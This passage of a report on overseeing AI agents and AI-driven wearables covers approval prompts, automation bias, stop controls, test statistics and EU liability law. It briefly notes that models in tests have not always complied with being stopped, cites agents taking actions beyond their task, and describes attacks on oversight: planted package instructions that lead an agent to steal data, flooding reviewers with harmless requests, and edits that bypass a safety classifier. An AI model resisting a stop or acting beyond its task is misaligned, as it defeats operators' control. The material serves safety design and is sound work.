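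Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of experienced users. Newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

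That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't necessarily prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has started, so it can't replace approval when one command can erase everything.

### Why a careful check can still miss

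*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system does or proposes without enough independent checking. The drivers who hit an obstacle while looking straight at it may be an example. With AI agents, it can affect people who are making a real effort.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defects much more often on some tasks than on others. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people use websites with manipulative designs, both alone and while supervising an agent. Supervising an agent helped people avoid more of the tricks, but it also narrowed their attention to the agent's path and added mental effort.

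*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an agent permission to act. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group first wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

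| | Approve every action | Model asks about some | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved deleting the timesheet, when asked | 35% | 36% | 59% |

The group that set their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Yan calls this a gap between having a preference and committing to it. The result is tentative because recruitment was extended for this group alone, and the difference between this group and the model-review group was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

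Not every approval was a mistake, either. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but was unlikely to do harm. The timesheet deletion is more worrying. It was permanent, outside the task and described in plain language, yet more than a third of the people who saw each action individually approved it.

### Do fewer prompts help?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. On this view, asking for approval too often can reduce safety, because harmless requests use up attention the reviewer will need for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before sending a dangerous one.

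Asking for approval only before irreversible actions could save users a lot of time. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its public interface for developers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a thousand actions would require about eight prompts. Yan's participants spent roughly eight seconds on each action when they approved every one, so a thousand prompts would take them more than two hours. A user with only eight prompts could spend a full minute on each and finish in eight minutes.

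But people may not review carefully even when they have time. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions for approval, and people approved 46% of them. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since the study involved only ten prompts in two minutes.

The content of prompts probably matters as much as their number. Yan's prompts described each action but didn't say that the user had never asked for it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and that prompts make clear whether an action can be undone. A prompt that reads "Delete the live database and all its backups, permanently; you asked only for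 a change to the test copy" would be harder to approve by reflex than a line of code containing a volume number.

They add that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference and start asking less often, because someone who has clicked "yes" forty times may be tired.

If the system prompts people less often, it also needs another way to identify risky actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. The system first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

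The sorting can go wrong. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested an earlier version of auto mode with 128 requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear. The system missed a far larger share of dangerous actions than the 17% Anthropic had reported at the time, particularly because some file edits never reached the classifier. The requests were harder than ordinary work, so the result isn't an everyday failure rate, but the edits that bypassed the classifier were a real gap.

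Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review works better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files before running its tests. Every command would look routine, but the program that fetches the files steals data. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

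### Steps, plans or risky actions

Approving each step gives the operator the most chances to catch an error, but also the least reason to expect one at any one check. The agent also has to wait for approval at every step. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), one study participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

If a person checks the work only at the end, the agent can continue long after making a mistake. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, a check takes 15 seconds, and the agent goes wrong at step 5. It would then work through the remaining 25 steps, or 500 seconds, before the check began.

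- **Check only at the end:** the agent finishes all 30 steps, then redoes steps 5 to 30. With two checks, this takes 1,150 seconds.
- **Check every ten steps:** the user finds the error after step 10, and the agent redoes six steps. With four checks, this takes 780 seconds.
- **Check every step:** the agent redoes one step, but the user makes 31 checks. This takes 1,085 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues built a more careful model of this trade-off and tested it with 48 people. Checks at intermediate points reduced the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The advantage should shrink as agents make fewer errors. The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo a bad step. If a step is irreversible, a person has to check it before the agent acts, even if that slows the task.

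Approving a plan moves the decision to the start, when the user is still thinking about the task. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, not danger, but they show that people read plans. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of supervision with 48 participants on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based forms, but once such an action had appeared, these forms didn't improve people's success at intervening to the same degree.

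| What the operator approves | Effort | Delay | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step | Highest, and attention fades | A pause at every action | In principle any visible error; in practice 60% of unrequested actions in Yan's study and 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's |
| A plan | One longer decision | A pause at the start | A wrong goal or method, but not a detail the plan omits or a fault that arises later |
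| Only risky actions | A few decisions | Rare pauses | Only what the filter recognises as risky and the person then refuses; 54% of unrequested actions in Yan's study |

A product can combine these. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. For the family photos, the user could approve the plan to remove duplicates, let the agent move up to 200 files to the 30-day store without asking, and confirm any larger deletion.

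A muscle stimulator can't prompt as often, because a spoken question before every one-second contraction would make it unusable. The wearer could instead feel the whole sequence at the "tactile" setting, approve it once, and let it run within the caps. The stimulator would need new approval if it changed the sequence or the wearer picked up a different object. It shouldn't offer to move the arm at all if the wearer is holding a saw in the other hand.

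## How should a stop control be built and tested?

Caps and approvals still let some wrong actions through, such as a gentle bend of the wrist next to a saw blade, so the operator also needs a stop control. In factories, engineers treat the emergency stop as a backup. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide to the machinery rules, calls it a "complementary protective measure" and not a primary way to reduce risk. Because people use the stop when other protections have failed, it can't depend on the parts that may have caused the failure.

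### What a stop control has to do

A stop control has to work whatever the model does. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw would have worked only if the software had delivered them and the model had followed them. Models in tests have not always complied with being stopped, and even a model that would comply can't respond while it waits for a long command to finish. The stop control should therefore act directly on whatever carries out the model's commands. On a muscle stimulator, it should cut the current to the electrodes. On a computer, it should make the operating system end the agent's processes, including those in the background, and withdraw the agent's access to files and accounts.

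The stop also needs its own channel and power path. If it shares a program, cable or battery with the AI's commands, a single fault could both cause a wrong movement and disable the stop. The simplest solution for a stimulator is a switch in the wire to the electrodes. Pressing it breaks the circuit, whatever the software is doing.

A wireless stop button has no wire to break, so the device has to treat a lost signal as a command to stop. Suppose the button sends a signal every 0.1 seconds and the device stops after missing three in a row. If the radio link fails, the device stops about 0.3 seconds after the last signal. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, refers designers of wireless controls to a separate document, IEC 62745 (IEC, 2016).

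The wearer also has to be able to reach the control from whatever posture they are in. A factory needs a stop button wherever somebody might have to use one, but a wearable moves with its wearer, so its designer has to consider postures instead. A button on the right hip works for someone who is standing, but not for someone who is lying on that side or whose right arm the device is moving. The suit that Ho and colleagues used has 16 stimulation channels for each arm and leg and 16 for the torso, so it could pull either hand away from a button. Taking the device off is no substitute for a stop control because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, a wearer with an impairment may need someone else's help to remove it.

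The stop has to act within the time available. In the hot-pan example, only 1.2 seconds remained to send the signal and halt the arm, and a spoken command took all of that time.

Finally, the stop has to stay in force until the operator releases it. If the AI can restart by itself, the operator has to stop it in time after every restart.

### Software that kept starting again

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how dangerous a temporary override can be. They involved MCAS, which was conventional flight-control software, not AI. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

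On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US transport accident investigators, the software pushed the nose down for ten seconds once the flaps were up. The pilots countered the push with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but about five seconds after they finished, the software pushed the nose down again. Later, it did this more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, though the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

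Pilots could stop or reverse the software at any time with the trim switches. But using the switches also reset the software after five seconds, according to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT. The design assumed that pilots would return the aircraft completely to neutral trim each time. If they did less, the errors could add up. For example, if the software moves the stabiliser ten units and the pilots move it back eight, the stabiliser is ten units out of position after five rounds.

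Boeing had also disabled an override that pilots might use by instinct. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts any automatic nose-down trim on a 737. But MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling up, so Boeing turned off this interruption while MCAS was active.

Only two cutout switches beside the thrust levers could keep the system stopped. A different crew had used them the day before, when the same aircraft had the same fault. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, had warned them that the aircraft was diving. When the captain switched the power back on, the fault returned almost immediately, so he cut it again and the crew flew on to Jakarta with manual trim.

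The captain didn't report using the switches, and they were back in their normal position after landing. KNKT notes that finding them in cutout would have given the maintenance engineer more information. If a shared device keeps a visible record of every stop, the next operator gets the warning too.

The second crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 157 people. After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had required the flight manual to tell pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew apparently moved them to cutout, but the nose was still trimmed too far down. Cutout removed all power from the stabiliser motor, so the pilots' own electric trim switches stopped working too, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short electric trim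 inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later the software pushed the nose down again. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, opposing this movement became increasingly difficult and eventually impossible.

The crew used the right switches, but these stopped the software without reversing what it had already done, and also disabled the easiest way to reverse it. A stop control should remove the AI's authority and leave the operator's own controls working. On a powered wheelchair with an AI driver, for instance, the stop should disconnect the AI but not the joystick.

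Boeing's redesign addressed the repeated activations. According to the FAA's deputy administrator, MCAS would no longer operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It could also operate only once unless the problem had been "completely resolved" (Shepardson, 2019).

### Cut the power or stop first?

Cutting the power is the quickest way to stop a motor, but whatever the motor was holding up may fall. IEC 60204-1 therefore distinguishes three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric and Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* describe in nearly the same terms:

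- **Category 0** removes power from the actuators immediately, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it.
- **Category 2** makes a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a fault could restart a machine that still has power. Category 2 leaves the power on, so it suits an ordinary pause. According to Schneider Electric's summary, a risk assessment determines which kinds of stop a machine needs.

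A Category 1 stop depends on the machine still being able to brake or lower itself properly. A separate timer can cut motor power if the machine takes too long. If an exoskeleton normally takes 1.5 seconds to lower a raised leg, the timer could cut power after two seconds, even if the controller has frozen. The leg might then drop the last few centimetres, but that is probably better than the motor continuing to push.

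A second standard, ISO 13850, covers the emergency stop. Its 1996 edition, since replaced, already required that a single human action start the stop (ISO, 1996). Pressing a button meets this requirement, while running to another room to kill a list of processes clearly does not. A spoken phrase is arguably a single action, but it works only if the software recognises the words.

ISO's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2006 edition, adds that the button should be red on a yellow background where practicable and that its parts must tolerate moisture and vibration, which matters for anything worn against sweaty skin. The design must also prevent accidental presses. Emergency-stop buttons normally latch, meaning they stay pressed until someone releases them. Releasing the button only permits a restart, and starting the machine again takes a separate command, whereas MCAS could restart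 without one.

These standards are for machinery and may not legally apply to a muscle stimulator or an AI agent, but their distinctions are still useful for working out what each device should do.

### What each device should do when it stops

The right safe state depends on what the body or the computer is doing at the time. The suggestions below are inferred from the hazards rather than taken from a standard.

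| Device and situation | Danger of simply cutting power | Safe state | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle stimulator, empty hand | Little | Current off, muscle slack | 0 |
| Muscle stimulator, hand holding a load | The load drops | Current fades while the wearer takes over the grip or puts the load down | 1 |
| Exoskeleton, wearer standing | The wearer collapses | Both feet down, then knees locked or a slow descent into a chair | 1 |
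| Prosthetic hand holding a cup | The grip may open | Grip held, no new movement until the wearer commands it | 2 |
| Insulin pump | Glucose and acids build up over hours | Automatic dosing off; any pause in insulin limited, with an alarm; then a preset background dose | None fits well |
| Brain stimulator | Symptoms may return quickly | The last fixed setting that the clinician and patient accepted | None fits well |
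| AI agent changing files | A file is half written, or moved but not saved | Current change completed or undone, then access withdrawn | 1 |

How quickly a stop should cut muscle stimulation depends on whether the user can grip without it. Someone whose own muscles work can usually take over the grip at once, so an immediate cut is fine. A person with a paralysed hand may depend on the stimulation to hold anything, so an immediate cut could make them drop what they are holding. Fading the current makes a sudden drop less likely, but it prolongs the burn if the object is dangerously hot. The stimulator can't detect which danger is worse, so a normal stop could fade the current over one second, and pressing again could cut it immediately.

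Locking the knees of an exoskeleton prevents a collapse but doesn't keep the wearer balanced. If the knees lock mid-step, a wearer may topple unless they have crutches to steady themselves, and even then they may not manage it. The controller could put the foot down before locking, but if the step itself was the mistake, perhaps because it was towards a stair, finishing it would cause the harm the stop was meant to prevent. A stop control for walking therefore has to be tested at several points in the step.

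An insulin pump's stop control has to treat automatic dosing and insulin delivery separately. If a wearer notices an overdose at midnight, presses stop and falls asleep, suspending all insulin until morning may make them ill from too little insulin. Automatic dosing should stay off until the wearer turns it on again, but insulin can resume after, say, an hour, at the background rate their clinician set. An alarm should sound before it resumes, so that a wearer whose glucose is still low can extend the pause.

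Developers can make file operations safe to interrupt. Suppose an agent has to move 1,000 files to another disk. If it copies each file, checks the copy and only then removes the original, a stop after 400 files leaves 400 on the new disk, 600 on the old one and at worst one duplicate. If it deletes each original before writing the copy, the same stop could lose a file. As with deletions, the storage system should enforce this order, not the agent. A stop can also hold emails and payments that are still waiting in a queue, but it can't recall those already sent.

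### Letting go as a way to stop

An emergency button requires the operator to press it when something goes wrong. With a *hold-to-run* control, the machine moves only while the operator keeps pressing, so it stops if they faint, fall or drop the control.

The weakness of a hold-to-run control is that frightened people don't always let go. A three-position enabling switch lets the machine move only while the operator holds it in the middle position, and stops the machine if they release the switch or squeeze it harder. The American robot safety standard, as quoted in a Farnell datasheet, requires such a switch on the handheld controls people use to teach robots. A note in the standard refers to tests in which people reacted to an emergency either by releasing an object or by holding on more tightly. Unlike a hold-to-run control, an enabling switch doesn't start movement but only permits movement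 that another command requests, so it suits a machine whose commands are chosen by an AI.

Dmarktech's *HE1B Enabling Switches* explains that when a person who has squeezed the switch relaxes their grip, the switch doesn't turn on again as their hand passes back through the middle position. The machine therefore stays stopped while they recover from the fright.

IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* suggests that these switches could be useful well beyond robots, though IDEC sells them. IEC (2020) also cites a growing range of applications as a reason for revising its standard on them.

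A wearer of a muscle stimulator could hold the switch in a hand the device doesn't stimulate. Stimulation might close the fingers of the other hand around the switch and keep it in the middle position against the wearer's will. Many tasks need both hands, including the pill bottle in the Chicago study. For those, the switch could go under a foot, as long as the device can't move that leg. Holding the switch for a whole working day would be tiring, so it suits short, risky movements better than continuous help.

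For an AI agent on a computer, the equivalent would be a person holding down a key during a large deletion. This can ensure that somebody is present, although they can hold the key while looking at something else. It also doesn't help when a single request does all the damage at once.

### The stops in the Chicago suit

Ho and colleagues' suit stops when it receives a spoken command, when the joint doesn't move, or when the wearer moves against the stimulation. It handles voice commands and opposing movements in a separate process from the one that waits for the language model, which is better than sending "stop" to the model.

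A stop control that runs as a separate process may still lack a separate channel all the way to the muscle. The voice command starts at a microphone in the smart glasses, passes through speech recognition and reaches the stimulator through the suit's software. If the glasses disconnect or the computer crashes, the wearer loses the voice command. Ho and colleagues don't specify whether speech recognition runs on the local computer or over the internet, so a lost internet connection might disable it too. Each stimulation has a set duration, which could limit how long a stuck command continues if the suit's own electronics enforce it. A switch in the electrode circuit would let the wearer stop the stimulation in all these cases, but Ho and colleagues don't describe one.

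The halt after three seconds without movement mainly detects faults. It keeps the muscle from pulling indefinitely if a hand is jammed against a window frame. But three seconds is longer than the whole time available in the hot-pan example, and the halt isn't triggered by a wrong movement that goes exactly as commanded. After halting, the suit may also go on to the next movement.

Moving against the stimulation is the most promising of the three. The wearer needs no free hand and no words, and people tend to pull away from danger anyway. It also ends the whole interaction, so the wearer has to make a new request and confirm it before the suit moves them again. Ho and colleagues note that a collision has the same effect if it pushes the joint the wrong way. But the check only monitors the joint that the suit is moving. If the suit is bending the wearer's elbow and they step backwards to escape,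 their elbow may keep bending in the expected direction and not trigger the stop.

We can learn little about any of these stops from the user study, because Ho and colleagues don't report stopping times and used a separate medical stimulator with 26 electrodes instead of the suit.

### Could the wearer overpower it?

They don't report a test of this either, and whether people can resist a movement depends on its speed as well as on strength. In Tanaka and colleagues' experiment, people rarely managed to resist a very light finger press because it was over before they could react. Strength matters when the movement is slow enough to give them time.

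Suppose the suit bends the elbow with a turning force of 5 newton-metres, ignoring the weight of the arm. A wearer who pushes back with 8 newton-metres reverses the joint, and the suit stops. A wearer who pushes back with exactly 5 holds the joint still, and the suit takes three seconds to cut the current. A wearer who tries just as hard but can manage only 3 slows the joint, but it still bends in the expected direction, so the motion sensors register normal progress and the suit continues.

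To escape a stimulated grip, a person has to open the hand, which uses different and much weaker muscles than squeezing. Comparing the stimulation with the person's general strength can therefore be misleading. Guruvugari and colleagues' participants accepted a stimulated grip of about 4.3 kg on average, and most healthy adults can squeeze several times harder than that, but this doesn't show that they could open their hands against it. Arm position also matters, because gravity helps a person lower a raised arm and hinders them when they lift it.

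During calibration, designers could measure whether the wearer can overpower the device. After finding the strongest comfortable current for a joint, they would ask the wearer to reverse the movement, and lower the current limit until the wearer can do so comfortably even when tired. People with weak muscles would therefore get the weakest assistance, though they may need the most. To receive stronger assistance, they would need another way to stop the device.

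### People who can't speak or press a button

A stroke can both impair speech and weaken an arm, so the person who most wants a device to move their hand may be unable to use any of the usual stops. Alternatives could include a breath-operated switch, a bite switch, a pad beside the head, or an electrode over a muscle the person still controls well. Speech software could also treat any sudden loud sound as a stop, which would work for someone who can shout but not pronounce "EMS stop". Laughter and slammed doors would cause false stops, but these are harmless when the hand is empty.

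Brain signals alone are a poor way to send an urgent stop, because they can take more than four seconds to register, as in the drinking experiment. A designer could instead make the arm move only while the person keeps producing a signal, as with a hold-to-run control. For example, the person might keep their eyes on a "go" mark, and looking away in alarm would stop the arm.

Noise in the signal is therefore more often a nuisance than a danger. If the signal drops out by chance once a minute on average and bringing a cup to the mouth takes 30 seconds, about 39% of drinks will be interrupted. Ignoring any gap shorter than 0.3 seconds would prevent many of these interruptions, but would delay every real stop by 0.3 seconds. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a slow-moving cup.

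A carer can have a stop button too, as long as it can't also start a movement. None of these methods works for someone who is asleep, so protection has to come from limits set beforehand and an alarm that reaches another person.

Mueller and colleagues argue that users need immediate full control in an emergency, perhaps through dedicated controls, and must be able to discover easily that they can regain control. One way to meet both needs is to have the wearer use the stop once before each session, and to keep the device from starting until the stop works. This test takes a few seconds, reminds the wearer where the control is, and checks that they can still reach it that day.

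### How to test it

Boeing tested how pilots would handle unwanted MCAS activation by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as the software would have done. But according to the NTSB, the test didn't simulate the sensor failure that caused the movement in the accidents, so the pilots didn't get the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the accident crews had to deal with at the same time. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing didn't examine repeated activations and assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, saw a gap between these assumptions and what the crews did when several alarms went off at once.

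A test of a stop control should therefore create the original fault, with all its side effects. For a muscle stimulator or an AI agent, the procedure could look like this:

1. **Decide what counts as stopped.** For a stimulator, this might be current off and the joint at rest. For an agent, it is the last change to any file or account. Measure it with separate equipment, because the device's own log may be wrong when the device is faulty.
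2. **Inject faults.** Send a movement to the wrong arm, freeze the camera image, feed in a false joint angle, and hold a relay closed so that it keeps passing current after the software has told it to open. Have the software issue the same wrong command again after each stop.
3. **Remove what the stop might depend on.** Cut the network, disconnect the microphone, crash the main program and run the battery nearly flat.
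4. **Overload the computer.** Fill its processor and memory with other work, and test spoken commands in a noisy room.
5. **Change the situation.** Test the wearer sitting, standing and lying down, with both hands full and at the end of a tiring session.
6. **Check what happens afterwards.** Confirm that the device reaches its safe state, leaves the operator's own controls working, and doesn't start again when the network or power returns.
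7. **Use untrained operators.** Recruit people like the eventual users, including those with weak muscles or impaired speech, and don't tell them when a fault will occur.

Tests with people must use movements that are harmless even if the stop fails, such as a slow swing towards a foam block. Each person should face only a few faults among many normal movements, because people soon learn to expect faults. The dangerous combinations should be tested on a bench, with an artificial arm or a resistor in place of the wearer and copies in place of real files.

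The slowest stops matter more than the average. Suppose a device has to stop within one second of the button press. If 990 out of 1,000 stops take 0.4 seconds and the other ten take three seconds because the processor was busy, the average is 0.43 seconds, well under the limit, even though the device fails once in every hundred attempts. The results should include the slowest stop and the proportion that came too late, with each late stop counted as a failure.

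### How many successful stops are enough?

A perfect record in a small test is weak evidence. Suppose the true chance of failure is p on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance of no failures in n attempts is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives **p ≈ 3/n**

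If a stop control works in all n test attempts, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the "rule of three").

To show that a stop control fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a test needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The Chicago study had 72 trials, none of which tested a stop. If they all had, and every stop had worked, the result would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 4%. A rate of one failure in 25 attempts would be terrible for an emergency stop.

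| Attempts without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 72 | about 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one attempt fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim would take roughly 4,700 attempts. A team that repairs a fault should start counting again, because the earlier successes came before the repair changed the device.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high. If 10,000 people each need the stop once a week, it would fail about ten times a week.

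A test bench makes 3,000 attempts feasible. A machine can press the button, and at 30 seconds each the attempts take 25 hours. The results apply only to the conditions tested. If the team divides the attempts equally among ten conditions, such as a low battery or a lost network, it has 300 for each and can claim a failure rate below 1% in any one condition.

Using two separate stops can reduce the number of tests needed. If each fails less than once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both should fail together less than once in 10,000. Showing that each stop meets the 1-in-100 limit takes only about 300 attempts per stop. The calculation no longer holds if both stops depend on the same battery, which is a strong practical reason to give them separate power paths.

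Tests with people are harder to scale. At ten attempts per person, 3,000 attempts would take 300 people, and the attempts wouldn't be independent, since someone who can't reach the button will fail every time. The number of people therefore matters more than the number of attempts. If 12 people all manage to use a stop, the proportion of similar people who can't could still be as high as 22%. If those 12 are healthy 25-year-olds, we learn almost nothing about whether stroke patients could use it.

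Testers also have to combine the bench result with the human result. Suppose the electronics work 999 times in 1,000, but operators notice the error and press the button in time in only 80% of cases. The stop then prevents the harm about 79.9% of the time. Making the electronics ten times more reliable would raise this to just under 80%, so further effort should go into slower device movements, clearer warnings or a control that is easier to reach.

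## Who is responsible, and what do laws and standards require?

Suppose a woman holding a kettle of hot water in her left hand asks her muscle-stimulation suit to help her open an office kitchen window. The language model that controls the suit should move her right arm but moves her left, and half a second later the water scalds a colleague. A physiotherapist fitted the suit and set the current. One company made the suit, and another supplies the model over the internet.

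Mueller and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a faulty muscle stimulator moves a user's arm and injures someone. They ask whether the user, the hardware engineer, the software developer, the designer or the manufacturer is responsible. They don't answer, but suggest exploring such cases through fiction about imagined devices.

### Causing, intending and preventing

It helps to separate three things that usually go together when a person moves their own arm.

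| | Part in causing the movement | What they intended | What they could have done to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer | Made the request and confirmed it | Help with the window | Put the kettle down first; almost nothing once the arm moved |
| Model developer | Its model chose the wrong arm | A useful answer | Reduce left-right errors, or forbid this use |
| Device maker | Its suit turned the answer into current | A working product | Name the arm in the spoken summary, or block movement of a hand that is holding something |
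| Clinician | Set a current strong enough to swing the arm | Effective assistance | Choose a weaker current, or leave the left arm out |

Everyone listed in the table helped cause the movement and nobody intended it, so the last column matters most. The device maker had the most options and the most time, while the wearer had only a few options, all before the movement.

Criminal law in many countries requires a voluntary act, and a muscle contraction produced by a machine isn't one. But a court can also consider the person's earlier choices. In 1956 New York's highest court let prosecutors proceed against Emil Decina, who had an epileptic seizure at the wheel and killed four children. He couldn't control the seizure, but he knew he was prone to them and chose to drive.

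The same reasoning would apply to someone who switches on a suit knowing that it sometimes moves the wrong arm, then stands beside a colleague with boiling water. It would hardly apply if the manufacturer had never warned the wearer.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its maker may not be able to predict a particular action, and its user may not be able to prevent it. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame.

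Matthias's argument requires an unforeseeable error, and the error in the kettle case was foreseeable, even though the wearer couldn't stop her arm and no engineer decided that it should move. Ho and colleagues tested people with movements of the wrong hand because they expected systems like theirs to make that mistake. A company that sells such a suit today can't claim that nobody had thought of the possibility, even if it couldn't have predicted this particular incident.

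One reply to Matthias is that the wearer accepted the risk by switching the system on. This is sometimes fair, but she can only accept risks she knows about, and she can't accept them on her colleague's behalf. Manufacturers can also use this argument to shift blame to the wearer. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A wearer could easily end up in this position if her own arm did the damage.

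Product liability is a better answer because the colleague can be compensated even if nobody is found to have meant harm or been careless. It doesn't settle who deserves blame, and sometimes perhaps nobody does. In most cases, though, the practical difficulty will be that several people could have prevented the injury and each can blame the others.

### Who pays the injured colleague?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software, including AI software, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, which left it disputed whether software was a product.

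The colleague would have to show that the suit was defective, that he was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. He may not be able to prove what went wrong inside a language model, so a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

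The model can count as a component of the suit, in which case its developer may be liable too. If both companies are liable for €20,000 in damage, the colleague can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then settle their shares between themselves. The wearer's decision to keep hold of the kettle doesn't reduce the colleague's claim against them.

Part of the responsibility gap that Matthias described remains as a legal defence. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. The defence should fail for a left-right error that researchers have already described in published work.

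The directive doesn't cover the physiotherapist's work, which is a service. Anyone making a claim against her or the wearer would normally have to show carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What Article 14 requires

Liability law applies after an injury, while the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent injuries by setting conditions that "high-risk" AI systems must meet before going on sale. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight.

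According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name, has to build in suitable measures where feasible or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation or person using it. The people overseeing the system must be able to:

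- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last item rules out a stop that drops the wearer of an exoskeleton. All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. That flexibility is reasonable for a law that covers both exoskeletons and exam-marking software, but Article 14 sets no response time, failure rate or test method. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that European and international bodies were still developing standards for checking compliance.

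The requirement on automation bias is weak because people only have to remain aware of the bias. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, many drivers hit the obstacle even though they had been told about the car's limits beforehand.

Article 14 also doesn't suit home devices well. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity isn't a deployer. A hospital that uses an AI exoskeleton on its patients is a deployer, and it can train staff and post somebody beside the patient. A wearer who buys the same exoskeleton for private use has no organisation to do this. The provider must still make sure people can oversee the system, so nearly all of the protection for home devices has to be built into the product.

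### Which devices count as high-risk?

According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, an AI system in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, the AI must itself be a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one. Second, that product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks whether it meets the rules.

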